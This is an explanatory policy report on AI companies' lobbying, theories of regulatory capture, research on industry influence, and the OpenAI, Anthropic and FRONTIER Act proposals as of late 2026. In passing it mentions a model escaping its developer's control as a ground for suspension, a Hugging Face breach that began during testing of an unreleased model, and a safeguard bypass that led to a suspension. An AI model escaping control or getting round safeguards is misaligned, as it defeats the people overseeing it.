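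However, a threshold does not address competition among the largest labs. If one lab already spends $18 million a year on the required testing, the law costs it only $2 million more, while a rival that does no testing pays the full $20 million. Karpf makes this kind of complaint about Anthropic. The complaint counts against the rule if the tests produce mainly paperwork, because the law then burdens the rival and protects nobody. But if the tests find dangerous faults, making the rival run them too is the purpose of the law.

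Economists call the alliances that can form behind such rules "Bootleggers and Baptists". Both groups gained from bans on selling alcohol, the Baptists because they objected to drinking and the bootleggers because they sold liquor illegally once the legal shops had closed. R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The comparison helps explain how a rule can pass, but the safety advocates may still be right about the harm. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during the Bletchley summit in 2023, noted that even challengers to the leading companies were asking governments to intervene. They would have had little reason to do that if every safety rule protected the leaders.

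### Promises that forestall laws

Companies can also influence legislation by improving their own behavior. In a 2000 article, the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett argued that companies regulate themselves to make campaigning for a law less worthwhile. They found that American companies cut their toxic pollution when growing membership in conservation groups made regulation a greater threat.

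Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to the public, and organizing a campaign to pass it would cost 4. If companies voluntarily take steps worth 7, the law would add only 3, so the campaign is no longer worth its cost. The companies avoid the law, and the public is better off too, since it gets 7 instead of the 6 it would have had after paying for the campaign.

Voluntary measures benefit the public only if they last and are worth as much as they appear to be. If people believe a measure is worth 7 when it is worth 3, they give up a law that would have served them better. Companies can also withdraw a measure once interest in legislation has faded. Anthropic's pause pledge lasted less than three years, and much of what labs have promised governments is too vague for anyone to judge its worth. The White House accord of September 2026 may make Congress less eager to turn its terms into law.

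### Objections specific to AI labs

In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, Metcalf (2025) argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, by which he means powerful organizations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. Dickinson, citing Metcalf, points to rapid innovation, officials' lack of information, and the small number of large companies. All three conditions apply to frontier labs. A self-serving rule is also unusually easy to defend on safety grounds, because its opponents may seem indifferent to catastrophe.

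Dickinson would rely mainly on general laws about fraud, contracts and injuries, which no single industry can easily shape. That would reduce capture, but these laws do little to prevent harm. Capture can also lead to too little regulation. The experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* mainly worried that companies would obtain weak rules or none. A government that refuses to regulate because it fears capture may therefore give some companies what they wanted.

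Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *Anthropic Against Itself* that Anthropic weakens its own warnings by campaigning for particular policies. Labs' credibility matters because they are often the only ones with the data needed to recognize an early accident or near miss as a warning and explain it to the public. Critics had accused Anthropic of following an agenda after it supported California's SB 53, after its co-founder Jack Clark described using transparency to support further policy requests, and after it reported a spying campaign carried out through its product Claude Code. Leicht thinks these suspicions are exaggerated but still do damage. Skeptics discount what Anthropic publishes, so the company has a reason to publish something more alarming, which they then discount further.

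In the model of biased advice, a lab's warning has less effect when the lab has a reputation for wanting strict rules. If everyone believes the lab wants rules 0.1 too loose, a warning of "high" risk means a risk above 0.7, and the regulator responds with a policy of 0.85. If everyone believes the lab wants rules 0.1 too strict, "high" means a risk above 0.3, and the regulator responds with a policy of only 0.65.

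Leicht suggests that Anthropic do less politics and concentrate on providing information. Anthropic has since moved in the opposite direction by giving money to Public First Action. He also suggests that Anthropic could copy OpenAI's Greg Brockman, whose personal donations give OpenAI some deniability. That might protect Anthropic's reputation, but it would make it harder for lawmakers to know whose interests they were hearing. METR's access to Anthropic is a better remedy, because lawmakers don't have to trust Anthropic's motives to believe a warning from METR.

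Some people who want safer AI argue that those who take policy jobs at labs waste their talents and would do more good in government or at a nonprofit. They say investors force labs to maximize profits, so lab policy teams cannot publish proposals that would seriously hurt the business. Employees may avoid such proposals without being told to, since their pay and future influence depend on the company. Many of these employees came from safety organizations, so officials may also examine their proposals less critically than ordinary lobbying. The argument does not apply to technical safety research, where a lab's interests and the public's overlap more.

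In June 2026 Anthropic called for the government to have the power to block Anthropic's releases, which counts against the prediction about proposals. A defender of the argument could reply that the proposal had not become law and might hurt rivals more. The point about where people work is stronger. If a safety-minded person turns down a policy job at a lab, someone else will probably take it, so accepting the job adds only the difference between what the two would do. CAISI has a small budget and may not find a replacement. But someone with no offer from CAISI, or with real influence over a lab's decisions, could reasonably choose the lab.

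### Do the labs' replies hold up?

Labs and their defenders reply that officials need technical knowledge. Test results aren't enough, because someone could read every report a lab has produced and still not know how companies would evade a proposed rule. For example, a rule that applies only above a certain amount of training might miss a model that its developer improved afterwards with little extra computing power. Lab engineers would notice this gap early, but they could explain it in a public submission or a technical briefing, where rivals and independent researchers could correct them. The need for technical knowledge justifies sharing expertise and is also an argument for hiring more experts in government, but it gives little support to private meetings about what the law should say.

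Defenders also say that if a safety-minded lab stays silent, lawmakers will hear only from opponents of regulation. Milgrom and Roberts's finding about advisers with opposed interests lends some support to this argument, particularly in a legislature with few technical staff. A company's own statement that it can afford a rule is also more convincing than a nonprofit's. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* predicts that teachers, doctors, lawyers, the media and other professions whose work AI threatens will try to influence AI policy too.

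The reply is weakest on questions where the labs agree with each other. If they all want Congress to override state laws, hearing from one more lab won't correct what lawmakers are told. Lobbying can also turn into a race in which each side spends more because the other does, and the outcome barely changes. Leicht doubts that a moderate lab's endorsement will matter much as AI becomes more partisan, because he expects laws to pass when one side wins, not through compromise. Another lab is most useful when it can tell lawmakers something that neither a rule's opponents nor the nonprofits supporting it could credibly say.

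A company's support for a costly rule can be evidence that it means what it says, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often an insincere company would also support the rule. Suppose half of all companies are sincere and always support a certain rule. If insincere companies support it half the time, two thirds of its supporters are sincere. If they support it only 10% of the time, the share rises to about 91%.

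An insincere company may support a costly rule because it would burden rivals more or because it has little chance of passing. A company that backs a $20 million rule with a 5% chance of becoming law accepts an expected cost of $1 million, which is cheap for good publicity. The rule could even be profitable. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models an AI developer and the specialists who adapt its technology for particular uses. Weak rules that apply only to the specialists can backfire, but appropriate standards for both can leave everyone better off, because each can rely on the other to invest in safety.

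A company's support for a rule is better evidence of sincerity when the rule would cost the company more than its rivals, when the company keeps supporting it close to the final vote, or when it starts complying before it has to. Even then, a lab can sincerely believe that a rule will prevent a disaster and be mistaken, so lawmakers still need someone outside the lab who can check.

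## What have researchers found about AI companies' influence on policy?

Researchers have documented many ways AI companies try to influence policy, but the main studies since 2024 do not show that any company changed a final rule, or that people became less safe as a result. One team interviewed experts, another coded news reports, a third examined companies' arguments about safety technology, and a fourth analyzed the evidence in comments to US agencies. Their findings differ partly because each method detects a different kind of influence; private meetings, for example, rarely appear in news stories or public comments.

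### What experts believed in early 2024

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* draws on 17 interviews that Kevin Wei and three colleagues held with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. The team did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

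| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Meetings, dinners and other direct contact with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding researchers or giving them computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts or sharing only favorable ones |
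| Status | 7 | Relying on the prestige of executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing officials through the press |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Giving money or favors to officials |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending officials more material than they can assess |

Some of the agenda-setting was ordinary persuasion, such as telling officials that regulation would make the United States lose an arms race with China. Experts also mentioned Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the 2023 White House commitments, because lawmakers may treat what companies already do as the starting point for a law. These examples are harder to classify, since the same safety framework could make a release safer and also narrow the range of laws that Congress considers. Wei and colleagues add that such agenda-setting is not always harmful.

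A former congressional staffer described a subtler tactic, in which companies shift the debate to technical details. The staffer compared this to debating the military about its own statistics, which the military knows far better and can produce whenever it needs them. Officials need technical details to write a workable rule, but a debate limited to those details excludes people who have no engineers, even though they may have a stake in the outcome.

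Most of the experts did not think companies had captured US AI policy, though many worried about how much influence companies had. Wei and colleagues call it capture only when industry influence causes a policy that goes against the public interest. It is hard to judge whether an AI policy goes against the public interest, because the experts named 14 different goals for regulation, from preventing harm to competitiveness. A rule that one expert considered a success could look like capture to another.

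The ranking is only approximate. Experts who see "agenda-setting" on a list are more likely to mention it, and seventeen interviews are too few to show that a channel with ten mentions matters more than one with nine. The interviews are also dated. One expert said AI companies were not yet trying to use regulation to keep out competitors because they had not successfully commercialized their products, but Anthropic has since filed for a stock market listing. Experts singled out donations as important in only four interviews, all held before AI companies and their leaders put large sums into political groups. The study is most useful as a record of what informed outsiders believed before the United States had any general law on frontier AI to enforce.

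### What 100 news articles contain

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked for reported conduct instead of opinions. They first drew up a list of 27 mechanisms that can enable capture, in five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political contributions
- conflicts of interest, such as officials who own shares in a company they regulate
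- pressure through the market, such as a dominant company dictating standards
- evading the law, or interpreting it in contentious ways
- influence on research and public debate

The team then applied the list to two sets of articles. The first was 25 articles drawn at random from 100 that researchers had shared in a private forum. For the second, the team searched Google News for coverage around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, which returned 24,629 results. They kept only Reuters stories, filtered the titles by keyword to get 683 articles, judged 181 relevant, and sampled 75.

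Two researchers independently labeled every article with the mechanisms they found in it. Their labels matched exactly for 21 articles, partly overlapped for 44, and had nothing in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. For example, one researcher had labeled the French AI company Mistral's partnership with a German defense startup as economic coercion of a government, but the team removed the label after deciding that coercion required an explicit threat. These discussions probably improved the final data, but the initial disagreement suggests that another team could get quite different totals from the same articles.

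Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances of the mechanisms they studied, and only 11 articles contained none. The two most common categories were evading the law and influencing research and public debate. Companies disregarded existing laws in 17% of the articles and interpreted them contentiously in 14%. About half of the articles also contained an argument meant to justify such conduct. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16% of all articles) and that it creates red tape (15%).

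Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' forum but only 3% of the Reuters stories. People moving between government and company jobs appeared in 24% of the forum articles and 5% of the Reuters stories. The researchers had collected the forum articles because they dealt with capture, so those figures are probably too high for AI news in general. The Reuters figures probably understate what companies do, since a routine meeting between a lobbyist and an official is seldom news.

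The team's choice of keywords may also partly explain why evading the law turned out to be common. The words that could keep a title in the Reuters set included "antitrust" and the names of large technology companies, so the search would find many stories about companies in legal trouble. Some of the conduct also has little to do with influencing regulators. For example, a company that infringes copyright to train a model may well be breaking the law, but it has not necessarily changed any law.

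Not every instance begins with a company. One of the 27 mechanisms is a government adopting the industry's framing of an issue, and in eight articles this accompanied an argument about competitiveness. Officials may have learned the argument from companies, or they may want economic growth themselves and agree with the companies.

The study's conclusion is much stronger than its method supports. Birhane and colleagues say the industry's power is so corrosive that policymakers should treat it as an emergency, yet they also say they did not measure how much capture occurs. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, a researcher says the team cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence. The list of mechanisms is still valuable because it gives other researchers specific things to look for. The number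 249 is best read as a count of passages that fit the list, not of rules that companies bent.

### Safety measures as arguments against rules

*Anti-Regulatory AI*, by Yew and Judge (2025), is the most direct challenge to labs' claims about safety. They argue that a technology can protect people and also help a company avoid or weaken regulation. They borrow legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 distinction between avoiding a law and changing it.

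Encryption can help companies avoid privacy laws. These laws mostly protect data that identifies a person, and companies can argue that encrypted data does not. In 2018 Google and Mastercard used encrypted data to find out whether people who saw an advertisement online later bought the product in a shop. The encryption hid each company's customer details from the other, but it also let Google learn more about what its users bought.

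Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities can help a company change or prevent a law. Labs' safety frameworks depend on these tests to show when a model needs stronger safeguards. But OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that the science of evaluating risk was "nascent", and Anthropic, writing about a California bill in 2024, said this immaturity "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge describe a loop in which labs present the tests as rigorous enough for voluntary promises but too immature for a binding rule, and then fund more research to improve them.

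A lab can adopt its own framework while asking lawmakers to wait for the science to mature without contradicting itself, because it can correct a framework much faster than a legislature can correct a statute. But the science will always be immature in some respect, so a lab that asks lawmakers to wait should say what result would be enough for them to act. Otherwise, the argument can justify any delay.

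In 2026, after the paper appeared, both Anthropic and OpenAI asked for mandatory testing. This counts against the strongest interpretation of the paper, that companies value tests mainly as a way to avoid laws. Yew and Judge's comparison with credit rating agencies has held up better. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate their bonds, which gave the agencies a reason to be generous. Anthropic's decision to pay Accenture, already its business partner, to evaluate its safety work creates a similar incentive.

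Yew and Judge selected examples to illustrate their argument and did not count how often companies use these technologies in this way. They also do not claim that the technologies fail to protect anyone. The examples show that a safety measure may serve two purposes, but not which one mattered more to the company.

### The evidence companies give to regulators

When a US agency proposes a rule, it must usually publish the proposal, accept public comments and consider them. Agencies also invite comments before drafting anything. Many researchers fear that large companies will use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) found little sign of this in comments about AI, in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*.

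The researchers collected comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information from 10 agencies. They removed short comments, near-identical letters from organized campaigns and other unsuitable files, which left 2,664 of the original 13,698. They then used a language model to extract every source that a commenter cited. When tested on comments that people had already marked by hand, the model found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on their form. Finally, the researchers estimated how much evidence each type of commenter would supply in a comment of average length.

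| Commenter | Estimated citations | Compared with a business |
|---|---|---|
| University | 9.6 | 2.4 times |
| Civil society organization | 9.3 | 2.3 times |
| Government body | 8.6 | 2.2 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | 1.7 times |
| Business | 4.0 | – |
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.6 times |

Businesses mostly cited websites, while universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses. Tran and colleagues suspect that companies write informally and leave the legal case to their trade associations. If so, counting only companies' own letters would underestimate what the industry tells an agency.

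The researchers also found that more than half of commenters cited their own organization's work at least once, but 38 commenters made 55% of these self-citations. Ten of the 38 were businesses and 13 were civil society organizations. About 40% of the research that universities cited was their own, compared with about 16% for businesses, so the figures do not support the paper's suggestion that businesses refer to their own research most often. Businesses did stand out for citing their own research before it had been peer reviewed. They did so in 64% of cases, although this figure rests on only 117 citations.

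Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers", meaning they bring in varied evidence and leave officials a range of options. They call businesses "issue advocates", which use evidence to support one option. Citation counts are weak support for these labels. A group can cite nine sources that all favor the same policy, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not record which policies a comment endorsed. A lab might also cite nothing because its most useful evidence is an unpublished test result. The business category includes all kinds of companies, so it provides little evidence about frontier labs.

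The finding weakens the labs' defense that officials need companies' knowledge. Public comments are an obvious place to share that knowledge, but on average businesses' comments contained less evidence backed by documentation than those of almost any other group.

### Has a company changed a final rule?

None of the four studies compares what a company asked for with what a government would have done otherwise.

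| Study | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* | What informed outsiders believe, including about private contacts | Whether they are right |
| Birhane and colleagues | Conduct that journalists reported | How common it is, and whether it worked |
| Yew and Judge | How a safety measure could serve a company's political interests | How often it does, and with what effect |
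| Tran and colleagues | Which sources commenters gave to agencies | Whether officials used them |

Of these studies, Yew and Judge's comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, in its examination of Google's 2021 submission on the draft AI Act. Google asked the EU to exclude open-source software, and the final law exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk. But Google also wanted the law to prioritize privacy technologies that would have made some of the law's data requirements hard to meet, and the final text has no explicit exemption for those. If Google's submission won the first exemption, it is unclear why it didn't win the second. Other companies and programmers had their own reasons to want an open-source exemption, and they may have persuaded lawmakers, or lawmakers may have decided on their own.

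A company's influence on policy is easy to overestimate. Suppose a company asks for ten changes to a draft rule and the agency makes six. If the agency would have made five of those anyway, because its own staff or other commenters had raised the same points, the company caused only one change, and that change might have improved the rule.

Research on other industries is mixed, according to a summary by Tran and colleagues. Early studies of US rulemaking found little evidence that businesses had disproportionate influence, but later studies with more data found that they did. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that in roughly two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it had not changed the binding text in response. Love argues that agencies discuss comments, especially from well-resourced groups, partly to protect themselves in court. A company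 that is cited often in a final rule may therefore have had little influence on it.

Researchers can't yet repeat Love's approach for most AI policy, because many of the proposals and requests in Tran's collection have not led to a rule. One expert told Wei's team that 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior European Commission members in 2023 were with industry. This suggests unequal access, but meeting records don't show what anyone asked for or whether they got it.

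Even a perfect comparison of drafts and final rules would miss the channel of influence that the experts mentioned most often. If a company convinces officials that a problem does not need a law, there is no draft to compare. Researchers would have to learn why officials lost interest, probably from interviews or internal documents. The lack of proof in these four studies is therefore weak evidence that companies have no influence.

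Showing that a company's influence made people less safe would be harder still. A researcher would need to know what the stronger rule would have required, whether companies would have obeyed it, and which accidents it would have prevented. If the rule was meant to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened, there may be no cases to count. Researchers can usually establish something more modest, such as that a change removed a test that had been finding serious faults.

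### Safeguards against capture

Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding for research, stronger transparency and ethics requirements, better access for outside groups to policymaking, and procedural protections. These safeguards would be worth having even if capture turned out to be rare.

With more in-house experts, officials could check a company's claims instead of relying on its explanation. Yew and Judge would have officials examine the business reasons for a technical measure as well as whether it works. Dickinson warns that lawmakers who act in haste may expose the public to capture, since they will turn to companies for the knowledge they lack. This is a reason to hire experts early, though it could also become another excuse to delay legislation. The main objection to hiring experts is that companies can hire them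 away. One of Wei's interviewees expected whoever wrote the first AI rules to be highly sought after by industry. A waiting period before officials may join a lab would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it might also discourage engineers from entering government. Paying them better would help, but legislatures are often reluctant to do so.

Independent funding is meant to help academics who need money and computing power that mostly come from companies. A company can bias research without changing anyone's opinion, by funding people who already agree with it. Foundations can do the same, so replacing company grants with charitable ones would change the bias but might not remove it. Governments could instead charge large labs a fee and have an independent panel award the money as grants. Researchers would still need a lab's permission to study an unreleased model, unless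 a law gave them access.

Disclosing contacts between officials and companies would take fewer resources. Officials could publish the date of each meeting, who attended and which changes the company requested. Researchers could then compare those requests with the final rule, which they can't do now. Companies might respond by moving sensitive conversations to social events or leaving them to trade associations, so a disclosure rule would have to cover both. It should also exempt the technical details in safety reports, which could help attackers.

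Wider access for outside groups would bring in evidence that companies leave out, and Tran's figures suggest that universities and civil society organizations have plenty to contribute. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that AI companies are not the only groups with a stake in the rules, so officials would need to ask all participants, including the ones they like, who funds their work.

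Birhane and colleagues look to the campaigns against tobacco companies, where reformers have called for a separation between public and private interests and binding rules on contact between government and industry. They also suggest public campaigning, lawsuits and independent audits, because officials already influenced by an industry are unlikely to restrain it themselves. The comparison with tobacco has limits, because CAISI and UK AISI need a lab's cooperation to test a model before its release, and a complete separation would end that testing. A health ministry, by contrast, can measure the harm from cigarettes without a manufacturer's help.

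Governments could separate their technical work with labs from the labs' lobbying. A lab's engineers would work with government testers as closely as necessary, while its requests about legislation would go to different officials and into a public record. The lab could then no longer use a meeting about a dangerous fault to lobby privately against a law requiring it to report such faults. Other experts should still review the testers' findings from time to time, in case regular contact with the lab has made the testers too trusting.

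## What do labs seek in Washington, and what do they spend there?

OpenAI and Anthropic both want Congress to pass binding rules for frontier models that would replace some state laws. They disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a release. Congress had passed neither company's proposal by December 2026. By then, OpenAI's president and Anthropic had each given far more to political groups than either company reported spending on lobbying in any quarter.

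### OpenAI's two proposals

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for protection from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation. Under the plan that Lehane (2025) submitted, companies could choose to let the Commerce Department examine their models. Those that did would get protection from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models, and an easier route to government contracts. Insurance Journal (2025) quoted Lehane as saying that part of the incentive should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff".

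Under this plan, officials would have learned more about the models but gained no power to make a company fix what they found. Lehane justified the request by citing 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. Most bills never become law, however. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports a trade group's count for all of 2025: states introduced 1,134 AI bills and enacted 131, or about 12%.

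Fifteen months later, OpenAI offered much more. Its blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on June 2, 2026, would require testing for the most capable models.

| | March 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Federal testing** | Voluntary | Required before public release, once CAISI is ready |
| **Government power to block a release** | None | None; CAISI would recommend changes |
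| **Liability** | Protection for companies that take part | No blanket protection |
| **State laws on frontier safety** | Overridden for companies that take part | Overridden once a federal framework is in place |

Under the blueprint, a developer would publish CAISI's findings and explain how it responded. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, for example because it had too few staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. The deadline would stop a slow agency from holding up a launch indefinitely, but it would also let Congress make the tests worthless by underfunding them. OpenAI does ask for permanent funding, faster hiring and access to classified computers for CAISI.

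The blueprint would also require companies to report serious incidents "involving deployed models". The attack on Hugging Face less than six weeks later began in a test of an unreleased model, so a law with that wording might not have covered it.

Lehane has attributed some of OpenAI's newer positions to the jump in models' capabilities, but politics may have mattered as much. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. An executive order that December directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws, but states kept passing them. In Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*, a person familiar with the industry's thinking complained that states were getting ahead of any federal override and that companies were growing impatient.

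OpenAI proposes that Congress adopt the main duties in the laws of California, New York and Illinois and then override state laws on the same risks, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presents the state laws as the groundwork for a national standard and eventually a global one led by the United States. OpenAI wanted relief from state laws in both years, but in 2026 it was willing to accept much more federal regulation to get it.

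### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, published in June 2026, would let the government block a dangerous model, a power OpenAI would not grant. The framework covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by developers with large AI revenues or research budgets. Anthropic says Congress should override state safety laws only with a federal law at least as strong as this framework. States could still regulate other subjects, such as child safety and consumer protection.

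Anthropic has since turned its ideas into a draft bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, outside evaluators would regularly review each covered developer. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. To stop the model, Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

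The judge could halt a model only over a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Automated AI research, the fourth danger in the June framework, would not be grounds for an order.

These thresholds define the size of the harm precisely, but not its likelihood. A judge might have to decide, for instance, whether a 1% chance of a $100 billion cyberattack is a foreseeable risk of more than $1 billion in damage. The government would also have to prove its case before any harm had occurred, using evidence that may come mostly from the developer.

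Anthropic has an obvious interest in this procedure. Commerce suspended Fable 5 in June by letter, without giving public reasons. If Anthropic's bill had been law and had covered that kind of order, Commerce would first have had to persuade a judge that the bypass Amazon's researchers had found could lead to a catastrophe. A court hearing would protect all developers from arbitrary or politically motivated orders, but it would also leave a dangerous model in use for longer.

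The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. That meets the condition Anthropic set in June only if the bill is as strong as the framework, and critics have a reason to doubt that it is, because the fourth risk is missing.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind and xAI agreed to voluntary federal testing in May 2026, and Google, Meta and xAI all signed the White House accord in September. It is less clear what the three companies want from Congress, since signing the accord did not commit them to support a law with the same requirements.

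All three stand to gain or lose from such a law. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists them, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, among the firms that an early version of the main House bill would have covered.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released that early version on June 4 as a 269-page discussion draft. On July 23 they introduced the draft's main safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes three tiers of developers, each of which must also meet the duties of the tiers below it. The bill measures revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

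| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, and undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Keep a licensed outside verifier for continuing assessment |

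The FRONTIER Act's computing threshold is ten times as high as Anthropic's. A model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under Anthropic's framework if its developer was big enough, but not under the Act. The Act also counts computing used for any later substantial modification, so a further 5 × 10²⁵ operations would put the same model over the threshold. A developer that found a way to improve its model with little computing could still stay below it. A new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

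The verifier would judge whether the model's expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk that remains after the company's efforts to reduce it. This standard would allow a very useful model to be more dangerous than a less useful one. It would also require the verifier to compare, say, faster drug discovery with a small chance of an epidemic, and there is no agreed way to do that. Because each company would choose its own verifier, the bill would require Congress's audit office to report every year on whether the verifiers are independent.

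Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, which the Secretary could renew only after a fresh finding. The company could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Anthropic's draft would instead require a judge's review before the order. The FRONTIER Act would be faster in an emergency, but a company could lose weeks of business to a mistaken order. The 18-day suspension of Fable 5 would have been well within the time limit for a provisional order.

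Ordinary violations could cost up to $1 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $10 million a day. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, paying $1 million every day for a year would take about 0.7% of that revenue. That may not be enough to deter a company that expects a large advantage from releasing first. Anthropic's June proposal to tie penalties to global revenue would be a better deterrent, provided the percentage was high enough.

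OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's draft both include protection for whistleblowers, which goes beyond what the July bill contained. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gave employees no way to report violations.

### From a ceiling to a floor

Most of the opposition to the bill concerns its treatment of state law. The June draft would have frozen for three years state laws on how companies develop AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), 203 state lawmakers opposed the freeze, warning that the industry would use it in court to get state measures struck down. Unions and consumer groups also objected.

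Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause before introducing the bill. Section 9 of the July version bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could not add stricter rules than the federal ones in these areas, but they could still protect minors, regulate how people use AI and apply general laws to AI companies.

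On November 19, Trahan released a new summary that replaced this ceiling with a floor. Suppose federal law gave a lab 15 days to report an incident and a state gave it three. A ceiling would override the state's deadline, while a floor would leave it in force. Either would override a state deadline of 30 days.

A floor would protect the public from a weak federal law, but companies would not get the single standard they have asked for. It could also lead to difficult court cases. If a state required faster reports than the federal government but from fewer companies, a judge would have to decide which law protected people more.

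The industry's case for a single standard rests partly on cost. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster adoption of AI. Complying with many different state laws surely costs companies something, but this estimate mostly reflects the group's own optimistic assumptions about AI.

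A ceiling also creates a timing problem. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute praised the July bill but asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write some of the most important rules. If the ceiling took effect at once, the public could lose state protections months before the federal ones existed.

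### Where the bill stands

No version had passed either chamber by December 2026. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte said that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined AI package could be ready for a House vote in December. But Lau and colleagues reported on December 1 that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte because he had not agreed to the changes. She had not released the full text of the new version. If the bill did not pass before the end of the Congress, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January.

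The election made a federal floor more likely. Democrats will control both chambers, and Representative Ted Lieu, who will hold the fourth-ranking post in the House Democratic leadership, says he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that he is also writing his own testing and auditing bill. But most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so the 56 Democratic senators would need at least four Republicans to join them, and President Trump could still veto the result.

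Lieu's other bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down dangerous systems. He introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing, so it might not have covered the breach that prompted it. The FRONTIER Act would come closer to covering it, because it would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use as well. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that one of the act's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containment after the breach.

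*What They're Saying*, a collection of praise for the July bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, includes no labs among the supporters. They are mostly safety organizations and policy researchers, one of whom called it by far the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere. TechNet, a trade group for technology executives, responded to the bill's introduction with a statement calling the broader June draft "a constructive starting point".

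The labs' own proposals are a better guide to which version they would prefer. OpenAI wants one national framework, and Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, so the July ceiling suits both better than the November floor. Anthropic might still object that the July bill is weaker than its framework. OpenAI would probably dislike the Secretary's power to suspend a model. It would probably welcome an addition in the rewrite that, according to Politico's account, cited by Lau and colleagues, would require companies to disclose their progress toward AI that improves itself. OpenAI had asked for something similar in June, though other groups were worried about the same danger.

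### What the lobbying reports show

Companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. Infobae gives these figures from the filings for July to September 2026, including one from the chipmaker Nvidia.

| Company | Reported spending | Accounting method |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | Tax code |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | Lobbying law |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | Lobbying law |

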